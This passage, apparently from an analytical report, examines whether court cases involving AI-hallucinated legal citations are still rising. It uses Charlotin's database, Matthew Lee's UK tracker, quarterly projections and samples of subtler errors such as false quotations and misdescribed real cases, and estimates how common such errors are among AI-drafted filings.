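That leaves three causes that could have affected both lawyers and self-represented litigants: more people drafting with AI, less checking before filing and more checking afterwards. The database doesn't record how many filings people drafted with AI or how many fakes went unnoticed, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the rise.

If better detection alone had produced the 14-fold rise in American entries between 2024 and 2025, courts would have missed 13 of every 14 cases in 2024 even if they caught every case in 2025, and about 27 of every 28 if they caught only half. Noland shows that opponents could miss even a brief full of fakes, but such a sudden improvement in detection, two years after Mata, seems unlikely. Wider use of AI probably accounts for much of the increase.

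Comparing countries doesn't settle why recorded cases rose. In June 2026, The Star reported 173 Canadian entries and 1,116 American ones. The United States has about eight times as many people, so Canada had slightly more entries per head, even though anyone can look up most Canadian decisions for free on the public database CanLII, which should make fabricated citations easier to avoid. Free access may do little to make people check citations, or it may help judges and Charlotin find more of the cases that occur.

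A better test would be to take a random sample of court papers from each year since 2022 and check every citation. Software could do much of the checking. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an AI agent built on GPT-5 found all the non-existent cases they had planted in excerpts from old briefs. But across all types of error, only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong, so people would still have to check the results.

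## Has the rise ended, and how large is the problem?

By November 2026, the quarterly counts in Charlotin's database were falling. Robert reported 462 cases for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The whole database held 2,334. Charlotin, who had told courts in September 2025 to expect an exponential rise, now said, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He attributed the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

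The 19% fall from the first quarter to the third may well disappear as Charlotin adds more decisions from the summer. The low figure for the fourth quarter is harder to explain by missing decisions.

### What the quarterly figures count

Each quarterly figure counts the decisions that courts made in that quarter, not the entries that Charlotin added in it, so the recording lag can affect these figures. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 entries for the years before 2026. The whole database had only 871 entries on 30 January 2026, so Charlotin must have added some of those 944 after that date and counted them under earlier years.

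The figures also cover all countries. Langham found 572 American entries from before 2026, and Vaquill AI found 1,492 American entries in total on 10 October, which leaves about 920 for 2026. Charlotin added only 150 entries worldwide over the next six weeks, so American decisions alone can't add up to 1,390.

### How much could the third quarter still rise?

Robert published the figures less than eight weeks after the third quarter ended. The count for the first quarter was probably well below 462 at a similar point after that quarter ended.

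Charlotin added at least 112 decisions from before 1 April 2026 to the database after 30 May. The November figures include 1,406 decisions from before April (944 plus 462). The 25 April copy of his page shows only 1,352 entries in total, including some for April. The 30 May copy of his list has 1,522 entries, of which 228 are for decisions made since 1 April, leaving 1,294 for earlier ones.

Some of those 112 may date from 2025 or earlier. The next table projects the third quarter's count under different splits, assuming it grows by the same percentage as the first quarter's did after 30 May.

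| Late additions that belong to the first quarter | First-quarter count on 30 May | Growth since then | Projected third-quarter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (all) | 350 | 32% | 496 |
| 84 (three quarters) | 378 | 22% | 460 |
| 56 (half) | 406 | 14% | 428 |
| 28 (one quarter) | 434 | 6% | 400 |

The upper rows are more likely, because by the summer Charlotin was finding hardly any more 2025 American decisions involving lawyers. In July, Langham counted 208 such entries for 2025, and in October, Vaquill AI counted 207. If most of the 112 date from early 2026, the third quarter will end up at about 430 to 500, roughly level with the first two quarters, which may still rise a little.

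This projection relies on a single earlier quarter, and Charlotin may now be finding late decisions faster or slower than he did in the summer. Still, the drop from the second quarter to the third is only 14%, and a recent quarter's count can easily grow by that much as he adds cases.

The acceleration seems to have ended. Until May, the number of entries added per day rose by at least a third every three months. Even with 496 entries, the third quarter would be only 7% above the first.

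### Signs of a fall since October

The total kept growing at almost its spring pace through the summer. It stood at 1,545 on 4 June, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, and at 2,184 on 10 October. That is 5.0 entries a day, compared with 5.7 between late February and late May. From 10 October to 23 November, the total grew by 3.4 a day, the slowest pace since autumn 2025.

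The count by decision date also looks low for this stage of a quarter. By 30 May, about 60 days into the second quarter, Charlotin had recorded 228 decisions from that quarter, or 3.8 a day. By 23 November, 54 days into the fourth quarter, he had recorded 117, or 2.2 a day. Both counts included decisions only a few days old, so they were incomplete in the same way, and the recording lag can't easily explain the difference.

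Robert may have received the figures some days before the interview came out. If they date from 16 November, the rate for the fourth quarter rises to 2.5 a day, which is still a third below the spring rate. The bigger uncertainty is how much time Charlotin spends on the database. He already found the work a burden in December 2025, and if he searched less in the autumn of 2026, the rate would fall even with just as many court decisions.

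The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker of British cases. When he wrote about his first case in February 2025, he knew of only two or three in the country. His tracker had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). It took about 18 months to reach 76 entries and eight weeks to add the next 24.

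Lee wrote that he had expected the technology to have improved enough by now that this would no longer be a significant problem, but that he "was proved wrong". His numbers are small, and he adds cases in batches, so some of the 24 may be older decisions he had only just found. He also includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. The tracker is a reason to doubt that cases are falling everywhere, but it is too small to outweigh a slowdown in a database with more than 2,000 entries.

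For the United States, the best check would be to repeat UNC Law Library's count of decisions that Westlaw and Lexis have marked. If the count for October and November 2026 is also well below the count for April and May, the fall is real.

### Are better models the reason?

Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". His explanation is plausible, because a chatbot that looks up cases before it answers is less likely to invent them. These lookups would also reduce errors by people who never check its answers, whom fines and warnings had not deterred.

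Better models do not easily explain the third-quarter figure. Because courts take months to rule, most decisions from the summer of 2026 concern filings from the spring or earlier, often written with the models of late 2025. In the Princeton experiment, free ChatGPT was less reliable by late 2025 than in mid-2024. If the models of 2026 are better, the improvement should appear mainly in decisions from late 2026 onwards, which fits the low fourth-quarter figure.

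A stronger argument for Charlotin's view is that the count levelled off while more people were using AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a study in which Stanford researchers examined 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. They estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance in Santa Clara County rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026.

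The exact shares are uncertain because changing a single setting in the detection software raised the flagged share from about 10% to about 98% on one sample of complaints. The researchers calibrated their estimates using known hallucination cases, which helps, but detectors have a poor reputation in this field. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises a different paper on court filings for relying on a detector whose benchmark contained no legal text.

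If the number of AI-drafted court filings kept growing and the number of recorded cases did not, a smaller share of those filings led to a recorded case. Better models could explain this, as could more checking before filing, perhaps with automatic citation checkers. Judges may also have become less likely to write about the problem because it is no longer new.

### Are the errors becoming harder to spot?

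Another possibility is that AI still makes legal mistakes, but different ones. Robert links to a Texas Lawyer article of 16 November whose headline suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations.

In Fletcher v. Experian on 18 February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem of hallucinated citations "shows no sign of abating", and cited Charlotin's count of 239 American cases involving lawyers. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a passage in which the court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

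A real case cited for the wrong point is harder to catch than a fabricated one. Looking up the citation exposes a fabricated case, but somebody has to read a real decision to notice that it has been misdescribed. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a decision is still good law, won't reveal the mistake either. If AI tools switched from inventing cases to misdescribing real ones, Charlotin's count would fall even if filings remained just as unreliable.

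Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how such an error can persist. According to Brinsa, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft and condense a brief. In January 2026 his opponents told the court that it contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of real cases. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500.

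Charlotin records the type of error in each entry, so his data can be used to test whether errors like these are replacing fake cases. The next table covers four sets of 50 consecutive decisions from stored copies of his list. In the table, a "subtler error" is a false quotation or a misrepresented source.

| Dates of the 50 decisions | Subtler errors only, nothing fabricated | At least one subtler error |
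|---|---|---|
| 4–17 November 2025 | 11 | 32 |
| 11–22 December 2025 | 7 | 33 |
| 31 March–8 April 2026 | 7 | 28 |
| 19–29 May 2026 | 6 | 36 |

Subtler errors are common, as the Fifth Circuit said. They appear in more than half of the entries in every sample, but usually alongside something fabricated. The number of entries with only subtler errors did not rise between November 2025 and May 2026, and may have fallen.

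Samples of 50 are small, and the last one ends before the slowdown Robert reported. Courts also miss more of the subtler errors, so the true share is probably higher. A shift may have begun in the summer, but the decisions Charlotin had recorded by the end of May showed no sign of one.

### How large is the problem?

Whether the number of cases is small, as Charlotin thinks, depends on what it is compared with. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) noted that the database's 719 entries at the time could be seen as "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation.

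By a rough calculation, the database has one entry for every 300 new civil cases in the federal courts, leaving out prisoners' petitions. Charlotin had roughly 720 federal decisions by early June 2026, almost all from the previous 17 months. Cohen-Sasson's data cover about 156,000 cases a year, so around 220,000 would have been filed in that time at the average rate. Each case can involve dozens of filings, so the rate per filing is much lower.

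Most of those cases involved no AI drafting, however, and a case without it can't contain a hallucination. Self-represented litigants allow a rough estimate of the rate among people who did use AI:

- People without lawyers brought 16.8% of non-prisoner cases in fiscal 2025, according to *Pro Se Automation*, a study based on official court statistics. That is about 26,000 cases a year.
- If Cohen-Sasson's 13.9% share of AI-drafted complaints applied to all 26,000 cases, AI would have helped write about 3,600 complaints a year.
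- If self-represented litigants account for 59% of federal entries, as they do for American entries overall, they produce about 300 a year.

This comes to about one recorded case for every 12 AI-drafted complaints, compared with one for every 300 civil cases. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. Some people use AI only for later filings, which would make the true rate lower, and some entries concern defendants or appeals. But the estimate shows that hallucinations can be rare in litigation as a whole and still fairly common among people who rely on AI to write their court papers.

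Both figures also leave out cases that nobody noticed or recorded. State courts hear the great majority of American cases, yet the database had fewer than half as many state decisions as federal ones. Unless people are far more careful in state courts, Charlotin is missing most of the hallucination cases there. His total is therefore a minimum and can't be turned into an error rate.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. The fraction that goes unnoticed may well be smaller in court filings, because the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes, but that is a guess.

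The number of cases is also a poor measure of harm. Many entries are about a single wrong citation that a judge noticed and ignored. Cases in which a court relies on a wrong citation are more serious. Langham found four American entries for 2025 and four for 2026 in which a judge was responsible for the hallucinated material. In H. C. v. Contreras, a California appeal from 28 May 2026, Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI and records one fabricated case. The appeal court reversed the judgment and sent the dispute back.
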